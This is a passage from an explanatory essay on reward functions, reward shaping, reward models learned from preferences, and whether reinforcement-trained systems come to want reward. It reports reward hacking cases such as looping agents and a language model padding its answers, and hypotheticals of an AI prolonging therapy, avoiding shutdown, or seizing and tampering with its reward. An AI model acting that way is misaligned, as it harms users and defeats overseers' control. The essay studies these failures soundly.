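- green then red (acceptable): G₁ + R₂
- red in both (unacceptable): R₁ + R₂
- green in both (unacceptable): G₁ + G₂

The two acceptable values and the two unacceptable values have the same sum, R₁ + G₁ + R₂ + G₂. The acceptable values therefore cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and the discount.

The designer can avoid this problem by including the last color pressed in the description of the state. A reward of 1 for changing color then expresses the task. So the result limits what rewards can do for a given description of the state, and a richer description often removes the limit. But a richer description also gives the agent a larger problem to learn. The number of possible histories grows very fast with their length, so adding the whole past to the state is rarely practical.

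Some of Abel and colleagues' other counterexamples matter less. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the system never reaches. Bowling and colleagues' framework excludes such cases because the two policies produce identical histories, which leaves no basis for preferring one. But inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some tasks that no reward function could express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

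### Goals that resist a single scale

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem and use it to criticize the reward hypothesis. A goal expressed as a Markov reward function must satisfy all five axioms, and they think some goals shouldn't. They mainly question completeness, which requires a preference or a tie between any two options, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared.

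Incomparability is different from a tie. If two jobs are equally good for Ann, a $10 raise in one makes it the better job. But if she can't compare a career in music with one in law, adding $10 to one still leaves her unable to compare them. A reward function gives each career a return, and two returns are either equal or one is higher, so it can't represent Ann's attitude to the two careers.

If this objection works, it works against utility functions too, since completeness is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A designer can also pick some exchange rate between happiness and justice so that training can go ahead, but people may later mistake that number for a considered judgment.

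Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also note that independence excludes many goals that are sensitive to risk. If a designer scores a gamble by its average return minus four times its variance, a certain return of 2 scores higher than a certain return of 1. But if each return has an even chance of being replaced by 0, the gamble between 0 and 2 scores 1 − 4 = −3, while the gamble between 0 and 1 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Independence forbids this reversal of preference. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in a similar example to their fifth axiom, but the variance penalty already violates independence. Goals with a hard limit, such as driving as fast as possible while keeping expected accidents below some level, can violate independence too.

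On reward functions, *Three Dogmas* recommends only that designers know what they give up when they write one and consider other ways to describe goals.

### Very different rewards, same best policy

If a goal satisfies all five axioms, its utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing apart from the preferences that the whole reward function represents. Many different reward functions can represent the same preferences.

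Designers use this freedom in *reward shaping*, where they add rewards for progress because a system learns slowly if it is only rewarded at the end. This can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Suppose there are four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. Riding straight to the goal then returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

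Now the designer adds a reward of 3 for each of the three moves that bring the bicycle closer to the goal before the final one. Each of these moves now earns 2 in total and each move back still earns -1, so every trip forward and back gains 1. The best plan is to go back and forth forever. Researchers ran into this problem in 1998, when a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding toward a goal, but not penalized for riding away, rode in circles around its starting point.

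Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus is always safe. (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.) The designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state, its *potential*, with 0 for states where the run ends. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

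[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. The last term is zero if the run ends, or shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever with γ below 1 and a finite number of states, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The bonus therefore changes every return from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

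For the bicycle, we can use potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 at the four positions and 0 at the goal. Moving forward still earns an extra 3, but moving back now costs an extra 3. The straight ride returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A ride with one detour forward and back returns 104, compared with 95 before the shaping. Both returns went up by 9, which is −Φ(s₀), so the detour is still 2 worse than the straight ride.

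Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Abel and Ho explain, a bonus without this form may change the best behavior.

Potentials can change a reward function almost beyond recognition. Klassen notes that we can use the values under the best policy as the potentials. In the three-cell corridor from earlier, with γ = 0.9, those are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, which gives the following rewards:

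| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top cell, up (wrong exit) | 0 | −0.81 |
| Top cell, down | 0 | 0 |
| Middle cell, up | 0 | −0.171 |
| Middle cell, down | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom cell, up | 0 | −0.19 |
| Bottom cell, down (right exit) | 1 | 0 |

Both columns rank all policies in the same way, even though the last column gives no reward for reaching the right exit. A reader who saw only that column might think the designer didn't care whether the system ever got out, as long as it avoided going up.

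### What leaves each function unchanged

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much one could learn about a reward function from unlimited data of different kinds. Usually several reward functions fit the data equally well, so the data identify the function only partially.

One of their theorems connects shaping to utility. If the return of a whole run is its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, then someone's preferences between all gambles over whole runs determine the utilities up to zero point and unit. The same preferences determine the rewards only up to the unit, shaping by any potential that is the same in all starting states, and the rewards for steps that the system can never reach. Such shaping shifts every return by −Φ(s₀), which corresponds to the arbitrary zero point of the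 utility scale. The designer is still free to choose a different potential for every later state.

This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, in which the reward function is unique up to its unit, because their preferences also cover histories that stop partway. If we stop a run in the corridor after the first move from the top cell, the original rewards give 0 for either move, while the shaped rewards give 0 for down and −0.81 for up. The two functions therefore imply different preferences about unfinished runs, even though they imply the same preferences about completed ones.

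If we know only which policies are best, we can infer even less. If we lowered the reward for the wrong exit to −1,000, the best policy would still be to go down. But the ranking of the other policies could change a lot, because any policy that sometimes takes the wrong exit would now score very badly.

| Change | Utilities of whole outcomes | Rewards for steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply every number by 2 | same preferences | same ranking of policies |
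| Add 2 to every number | same preferences | ranking can change if runs differ in length |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step | no equivalent, since outcomes have no steps | same ranking of policies from a given start |
| Lower the number for something the best policy never does | preferences between gambles change | same best policy, but the ranking of the others can change |

Adding a constant is the easiest of these to get wrong. The robot from earlier receives −1 per step, so its best policy is to reach its square as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to each reward, it receives +1 per step, and its best policy is never to arrive.

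A further problem appears when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two results with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for both results, and another gives +10 for one and −10 for the other. The average is 0 either way, so we can't distinguish the functions even with a perfect record of the best policy in this environment. But in an environment where the action always leads to the first result, it earns 0 under one function and 10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that an action's average reward could take any value wherever the probabilities of its results have changed. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the result of an action. Shaping by potentials doesn't cause this problem, since it preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount.

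### Judging an outcome by its reward

The reward for a single step doesn't show how good the resulting situation is, and even its sign can mislead. In the corridor, reaching the right exit earned 1 under one function and 0 under an equivalent one. The exception is when only the final state matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that, given a suitable axiom, the utility of a run is then the potential of its last state minus that of its first. If each step's reward also has this form, it equals the change in utility over that step.

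Returns are more informative, provided that the designer chose the rewards to represent preferences over whole runs, including gambles between them. Suppose three complete runs from the same start have returns of 0, 7 and 10. The designer then prefers the third run, and is indifferent between the second and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the third and a 30 percent chance of the first. The returns still describe only the designer's preferences, and measure anyone's wellbeing only under the further assumptions that Broome and Harsanyi argued over.

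Often the designer of a reward function only wanted the system to learn quickly or behave in a certain way. The +1 and −1 in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's recipe show which policy the designer wanted, but not how bad it would be to deviate from it. Likewise, a bonus for reaching a checkpoint doesn't show that anybody values the checkpoint for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies what happens when an AI system confuses what a person wants as a means with what the person wants as an end.

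## What does a reward model learn from people's choices?

For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Developers instead show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network to give the chosen response a higher score. That network is the *reward model*, and its score is the reward used to train the policy.

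Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reinforcement learning for language models has moved from preference reward models to rewards that a program can verify. But not every task has a checkable answer, and they still used reward models fitted to preferences in their own tests on clinical counseling and creative writing.

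### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to fit a reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. When the scores are equal, A is predicted to get 50 percent of choices. That rises to 73 percent when A's score is 1 higher, 88 percent when it is 2 higher, and 95 percent when it is 3 higher.

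The network starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each recorded choice, the training algorithm computes the probability P that the formula gave to that choice, then adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty, −log P. If the chosen response scored 1 below the rejected one, P is 27 percent and the penalty is 1.31. If it scored 3 above, the penalty is 0.05 and the parameters hardly change. Over many choices, the predicted percentages move toward the observed ones. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, the best fit scores A about 1 higher than B.

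The lead therefore measures how consistently people choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. Suppose 95 of 100 readers prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, while only 73 of 100 prefer sound medical advice to advice that is more fluent but subtly wrong. The fitted lead is about 3 for the letter without the typo and about 1 for the sound advice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities don't have this problem, because they come from the risks a person would accept to get one outcome instead of another.

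### Scores without a zero

Scores of 2 and 1 for two responses predict a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the first, and so do scores of 12 and 11, or −5 and −6. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean a response is neutral, and a negative score doesn't mean it is bad.

Scores for different prompts need not be comparable either. Lambert's textbook explains that people compare responses to the same prompt. If we added 10 to the score of every recipe and subtracted 10 from the score of every poem, the model would predict all the recorded choices as well as before. In practice one network scores both, so the gap between recipes and poems depends on how the network generalizes, and the data include no choice between a recipe and a poem that would test it.

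This does little harm when each response is a separate task. The policy can't choose its prompt, and a baseline such as GRPO's group average removes anything that all responses to a prompt have in common. But a system trained on the sum of its scores over a whole conversation could raise that sum by steering users from poems to recipes, because its replies influence what they ask next. A developer who compares a model's average scores on two sets of prompts can also draw the wrong conclusion, because the difference may come entirely from the offsets.

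### "Secretly a reward model"

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that fits a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. Their paper was subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The method starts from the training objective described earlier, the average reward minus τ times the policy's drift from its starting point. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the policy that scores best on this objective. If π₀ is the starting model, the best policy gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

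π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Training thus multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. We can turn this around and compute the reward from the change in probability:

r(x, y) = τ × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can therefore adjust the language model directly until these log ratios predict people's choices.

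Suppose τ is 1 and DPO raises the probability of one response from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers another's from 0.04 to 0.02. The log ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. Their difference is 1.39, so the model predicts that people prefer the first response 80 percent of the time.

"Reward" here means a number that anyone can calculate by comparing two versions of a model. The model doesn't receive this number, and the derivation doesn't imply that it internally represents or pursues it. The same calculation works for any two language models, however they were trained.

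Researchers don't always call this log ratio a reward. Jia and colleagues treat it in one of their assumptions as "an implicit value function", though they add in a footnote that it really corresponds to "a more complex combination of value functions and rewards". Rafailov and other co-authors returned to the subject in 2024 with a paper subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function".

### Choosing a step for what it leads to

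In games and robotics, people usually compare short clips from a longer run rather than whole responses. The standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more total reward.

A person's choice alone doesn't show the reason for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

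In reinforcement learning terms, the first Alice chooses by reward and the second by value. Marklund and colleagues model choosers like the second Alice with the Bradley–Terry formula, but add the value of the clip's last state to the rewards inside the clip. They then ask what happens if a developer ignores that extra term.

Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state s, and one ends in state A and the other in state B. The reward in s is the same for both, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value, V(A) − V(B). In the developer's formula, the same choice depends on the difference between the fitted rewards of A and B. With unlimited data, fitting makes these two differences equal. If such comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and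 value.

### The three-state example

To find out how much harm this does, Marklund and colleagues built an example with three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. A system that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε, at each step, and then arrives at the instrumental goal.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
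- The *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. From there the system always returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1 percent. In each round, a system that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A round therefore takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Always trying to move is the best possible policy. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 per step forever.

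The run never ends and there is no discount, so returns would be infinite. Marklund and colleagues therefore define the value of a state as how much more the best policy earns from there than it would at its average of 0.97 per step. With the common state's value set to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 100 − 0.97 = 99.03. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is −1 − 0.97 + 99.03 = 97.06, nearly as high as the terminal goal's.

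If the fitted reward equals value, staying at the instrumental goal earns 97.06 per step, while the policy that is best under the true reward earns only (97.06 + 99.03) / 102, or about 1.92. A system trained on the fitted reward will stay at the instrumental goal, where its true reward is −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds a threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε is 1 percent.

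A partial mixture can be enough. Marklund and colleagues say that a fitted reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value to the degree β if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive c, some k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k allow for a different unit and zero point. With β = 0.05, the instrumental goal gets a fitted reward of about 3.90 and the terminal goal 99.95. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.90 per step, while the best policy earns (3.90 + 99.95) / 102, or about 1.02. So a mixture with 5 percent value still selects the worst policy.

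Their main theorem generalizes this. For any fixed positive β, however small, the fitted reward selects the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. But if M and ε are fixed first, as they are in any one environment, a small enough β may be harmless. With M at 100 and ε at 1 percent, the fitted reward still selects the best policy until β reaches about 0.02.

### Why changes in value are safe

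Value is a forecast of future rewards. If a system receives the value of its state as a reward at every step, it can be rewarded repeatedly for the same future reward without ever reaching it.

The *change* in value doesn't allow this. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal would add 97.06, and moving on to the terminal goal would add another 1.97. The return to the common state would then subtract 99.03, so a full round adds nothing. Staying put adds nothing either. This is the same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. The average earnings per step over a long run are:

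| Policy | True reward | Value used as reward | True reward plus change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always try to move | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0.97 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 97.06 | −1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Value is also a good guide for a system that looks only one step ahead. From the instrumental goal, such a system would move to the terminal goal, because its value is 99.03 and the value of staying is 97.06. The values are a bad guide only when training adds them up over many steps.

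### How likely is this outside the example?

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the states with a high reward are hard to revisit and some states with a high value but a poor reward are easy to revisit. They find both conditions in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who used learned reward functions to train systems on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, which ends the game. One trained system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, another moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

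Their other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder might learn from comparisons of professional transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system could collect more reward by repeating that first exercise forever. Likewise, if people want a system to shut down and its fitted reward favors steps toward shutdown, the system might stay on to keep taking those steps.

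Both stories require a system whose training adds up rewards over many sessions or steps. They also require a fitted reward that depends heavily on value, though perhaps not in the exact proportions of the definition. Marklund and colleagues expect that definition to be too strict for real settings. They have no general theorem for larger environments, so the three-state example proves that severe harm is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

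### When advantage passes for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied a similar mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) and found it much less harmful. They assume people judge a clip by its *regret*, the return its steps lose compared with the best possible play.

In a task where each step gives a reward of −1, two clips of two steps each have the same total reward, −2, even if the system walks toward its goal in one and away from it in the other. The standard method therefore predicts that people are indifferent between them. But the second clip has a regret of 4, because the system wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Knox and co-authors found in 2022 that regret predicts people's choices better than total reward does.

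The regret of a step is the negative of its *optimal advantage*, which is the action's advantage under the best policy. If people choose by regret and a developer fits the standard formula, the network learns the optimal advantage, which the developer then uses as a reward.

If the model fits the optimal advantages exactly, using them as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative ones. So whatever the discount, the highest possible return from any state is 0, and a policy achieves it only by always taking a best action. The shaped rewards in the earlier corridor table were these optimal advantages.

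Real fits are not exact, and the missing zero point then matters again. Suppose the network adds 1.5 to every step in the walking task. Clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predictions don't change. But a step forward now earns 1.5 instead of 0, and a step back earns −0.5 instead of −2. The best plan is to walk back and forth forever, as with the bicycle and its badly chosen bonus. If the network instead subtracts something from every step, the system has a reason to end the run early, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues find the mistake harmless when the highest score in every state is 0, and risky otherwise.

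They tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 1,080 runs, they compared a policy that maximized the sum of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the best policy for the task ends the episode. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal.

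A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, when nothing happens and the reward is 0. This gives the fit a reference point, and in 30 grid worlds it moved the highest scores closer to 0. Mistaking the fitted advantages for reward even helped a standard algorithm learn faster than it did from the true reward, because a bad step lowered the score immediately.

### Why the two results differ

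In Knox and colleagues' theory, people subtract the value of a clip's first state, while in Marklund and colleagues' theory they don't. When two clips start in the same state, that value cancels, so both theories predict the same choices if each action always leads to the same result. When chance affects the result, the predictions can differ, because people in the first theory ignore luck, while people in the second judge by the state the system actually reached. In the three-state example, only the attempt to leave the common state depends on chance. The two theories agree about the choice between staying and moving on at the instrumental goal, where the harm occurs, so differences in the data there can't explain the different results.

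What a reward model learns from people's choices depends on the form of the fitted function. Marklund and colleagues fit one number to each state. A single number for the instrumental goal can't represent both that reaching it is progress and that staying there is a waste, so the fit gives the state a high reward. Knox and colleagues fit a number to each combination of state and action, which lets the network score moving and staying separately. Even then, comparisons between options that start from the same state don't determine a constant added to all of that state's scores. The scores are advantages if the constant is 0 and action-values (Q) if it is the value of the state. Adding up action-values over many steps can again count the same future reward more than once.

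Comparisons between chatbot responses nearly always start from the same prompt, so they have this ambiguity. Knox and colleagues argue that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems avoided its consequences somewhat by luck. A conversation has many turns, but the developers trained each reply as if it were the last, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The code is the same whether the scores are rewards or optimal advantages. If they are rewards, a discount factor of 0 is hard to justify, because it ignores everything a reply leads to. If they are optimal advantages, it is correct, because the best reply is the one with the highest score.

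The question starts to matter when a developer extends such training to whole conversations. Summing the scores makes sense if they are rewards, or advantages with the right zero point in every state, but the comparisons establish neither. Knox and colleagues also warn against relying on the standard method just because it has worked so far. They don't claim that regret describes all human preferences.

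### Process reward models

Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems have a related difficulty with words. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. At first people labeled the steps by hand as correct or incorrect, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and record how often the final answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75.

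That number estimates the probability of eventual success under a particular policy, which is a value if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) defines process reward models this way, and *AgentPRM* (2025) calls the quantity an action-value function. But *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of label and describes the score as the correctness of the step. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) says researchers often fail to distinguish reward models from value models, and reserves "reward model" for a model that predicts immediate reward.

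A model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one, so the chance of success after a step is an unreliable sign of whether the step was right. The difference shows up in tests. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on different kinds of labels, then tested how well the models found the first error in a solution and how well they picked the best of eight solutions. The score for finding errors (F1) combines accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones.

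| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Correct answers when picking from eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often attempts to finish succeed | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People's judgment of each step | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The success-rate labels gave the worst results at finding errors, despite having more than three times as many examples as the human labels. They gave the best results at picking answers, where a forecast of success is closer to what the task needs, but only by a little. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three sets of labels, at 66.2 percent.

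### Success estimates as rewards

The difference between value and change in value matters again if a developer also uses the step scores as rewards in training. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. The total advantage that another policy collects, measured against μ, equals that policy's expected return minus μ's. Since μ's expected return is constant, total advantage ranks policies in the same order as expected return.

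They also prove that action-values don't have this property, with an example of two choices in a row. The system first picks route B or route C, then a good or a bad action. The good action earns 1 on route B and 2/3 on route C, while the bad action earns 0 on route B and 1/2 on route C. The best plan is route B with the good action. Suppose the estimates come from a policy that picks route B and always takes the bad action. For that policy, route B has an action-value of 0 and route C has 1/2.

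| Plan | True return | Action-values added up | Advantages added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route B, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Route C, good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A system trained on action-values would choose route C and lose a third of the possible return. Jia and colleagues conclude that substituting action-values for reward is "theoretically incorrect". Their example shows that the substitution can fail, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

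In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) saw such a failure in an actual language model. They added to its reward an estimate of how likely a separate model, the *prover*, was to solve the problem from each step onward. The trained model learned to begin its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This line contributes nothing, but it earns a positive reward because a prover that could solve the problem before it can still solve the problem afterward. All four sample answers in the paper start this way, and only one reaches the right result. The same line earns about 0 if the reward is instead based on the change in the prover's chance of success.

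Random noise also contributed to this failure. Setlur and colleagues point out that action-values and advantages would have the same effect in an idealized version of their update that includes every possible next step. In practice the algorithm uses only a few samples, and subtracting the value of the previous state reduces the noise, as a baseline does.

Rewarding progress instead made accuracy more than 6 percent higher than rewarding the final answer alone, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. The prover has to differ from the model in training, because a policy-gradient algorithm already computes the model's own advantages and adding them again contributes nothing. But the prover doesn't have to be stronger than the model, and the smallest one tested worked best even for a larger model. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step, so its success doesn't show which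 steps are good.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics contest, describes the same redundancy. The developer added rewards for intermediate checkpoints and estimated value from the predicted chance of success. The advantage then depended only on the change in that chance, not on the checkpoint rewards. The developer subtracted only half of the estimated value so that the checkpoints would still have some influence while the predictions were unreliable.

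Adding up step scores can also favor longer solutions just because they are longer. Ten steps with a 0.9 chance of success add up to 9, and five such steps to 4.5, although the final answer is equally likely to be right. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned from summed step scores to write only thinking steps and never solve the problem. Replacing the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps helped, since extra steps can't raise a minimum.

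Scores from a judge can cause similar trouble even if they don't estimate success. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge rewarded a video-editing system for good habits such as inspecting its work. After 30 updates, the rewards for these habits were still rising but the rewards for finished videos were falling, possibly because the system used too many of its limited turns on the habits. The researchers got better results by rewarding the habits early in training and fading out those rewards between updates 20 and 30.

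## Does training on reward produce a system that wants reward?

Arguments about AI risk often rest on the inference that, because training changes a system so that it collects more reward, the trained system will try to collect reward. If the inference holds, a capable system has a motive to seize whatever computes its reward and to stop people from taking it back. Researchers call this behavior *wireheading*, after experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasant current into its own brain. Bengio recounts in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that such an animal soon does nothing else and eventually dies because it neglects to eat and drink.

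To infer that a system wants reward because it was trained on reward is to move from a claim about the learning algorithm to a claim about the policy. That step needs an argument, because in a policy-gradient update the reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the parameters. A system certainly could want reward, but the dispute is over whether training on reward is enough reason to expect it.

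### Who made the inference?

The best-known criticism of the inference is alignment researcher Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He says much of the field makes this mistake, including Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He also quotes a survey in which "the agent's job is to find a policy" that maximizes long-run reinforcement.

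These quotations are weak evidence for the charge. The learning algorithm's job is to find a policy, so the survey's sentence is true of the algorithm, and Sutton and Barto's line can be read the same way. But students can easily attribute the algorithm's goal to the finished network. Turner writes that he made this inference himself, even though his doctorate was on reinforcement learning theory. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, admits to the same mistake.

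*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for a related belief, that a model trained to maximize a reward will act in a way that maximizes it. The paper objects that training always falls short because of errors in approximation, estimation and optimization. This objection is about how well a policy scores, which is a separate question from what it aims at, since a policy can score perfectly without representing reward at all, or aim at reward and score badly.

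In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning typically involves creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", with "an inherent tendency" toward wireheading as the system becomes more intelligent. Turner quotes the passage in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023). Bostrom mainly had in mind algorithms that estimate the value of states or actions and then act on the estimates. His description has some basis for those algorithms, but applying it to a network trained by policy gradient requires a further argument.

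### Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities"

Turner's most prominent target is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 Turner named Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), also known as the "List of Lethalities", as an example of writing that predicted disaster from reward optimization, apparently on the assumption that reinforcement learning systems optimize reward by definition.

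The list, which appeared before Turner's essay, doesn't support that charge. In item 16, Yudkowsky writes that training hard on an exact loss function "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI then keeps pursuing in new situations. (A loss function assigns a number that training is meant to reduce, much like a reward with its sign reversed.) He gives the example of humans, who don't explicitly pursue the spread of their genes even though evolution selected them for it.

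Turner objects to items 18 and 19. In item 18, Yudkowsky argues that a system strongly optimizing its reward signal would kill us "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", meaning that its learned goal matches the training objective exactly. It would do so because deceiving or replacing the people who give the reward also produces a high reward. He doesn't claim that the system would in fact acquire reward as its goal.

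Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky writes that current methods, insofar as they work at all, can on paper only align a system with functions of its sense data and its reward. Turner replies that we don't know how to make a network care about those either. This is a good reply, and item 16 supports it, because if training can't reliably install a chosen goal, it can't reliably install the goal of getting reward. But here they disagree about what developers can aim for, and neither holds that reward automatically becomes the system's goal.

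### Bengio's stronger claim

The charge fits Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, much better. In 2023 he was fairly cautious, writing mainly about what could happen and describing AI systems that "realize they can cheat to maximize their reward" as one interesting case among several. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, goes further, saying that a trained reinforcement learning agent "continues trying to act so as to maximize the rewards it anticipates", even if it never receives any in deployment. The paper presents this as a preliminary fact and offers no evidence for it.

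The same paper describes an experiment that casts doubt on the claim. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. If we say that the agent still anticipated a reward there, then "the rewards it anticipates" would cover any learned goal, and the phrase would give us no reason to expect the agent to tamper with its reward.

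Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that understands its own training may tamper with its reward. It may notice that a high number appeared in a certain memory location every time it succeeded. They conclude that taking control of this location is the "correct" way to generalize from its training. They compare the system to a bear cub that learns tricks in return for fish and, once it is a strong adult, can simply take the fish.

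The bear, however, wanted fish before anyone trained it, and training only taught it a way to get them. A network doesn't start out wanting a number in memory, so the analogy assumes the point in dispute. A system can know what caused its past updates without wanting more of them, just as people can know that evolution shaped their tastes without wanting as many descendants as possible. In places the paper limits its argument to "a smart reward-motivated agent", for which the argument is much stronger.

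Turner also reports confronting Bengio after a talk at an alignment workshop. By his account, Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed, but later seemed to soften his claims. Another participant in the online discussion suggested Bengio had only meant that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner rejects this reading because he remembers Bengio talking about what trained policies do outside the situations they were trained on.

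### Optimized for one thing, optimizing for another

Vladimir Mikulik published the basic objection three years before Turner, in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). He distinguishes what something was optimized for from what it optimizes for. Manufacturers optimize bottle caps heavily, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue anything. Evolution optimized humans for replication, but humans mostly pursue other goals, such as starting a family or leaving a legacy. If people cared about replication itself, Mikulik remarks, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs.

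His main example is a system that developers train on mazes, with a reward for reaching the exit door. In training, every exit door is red. The developers then freeze the policy and test it in new mazes, where the exit doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The system might:

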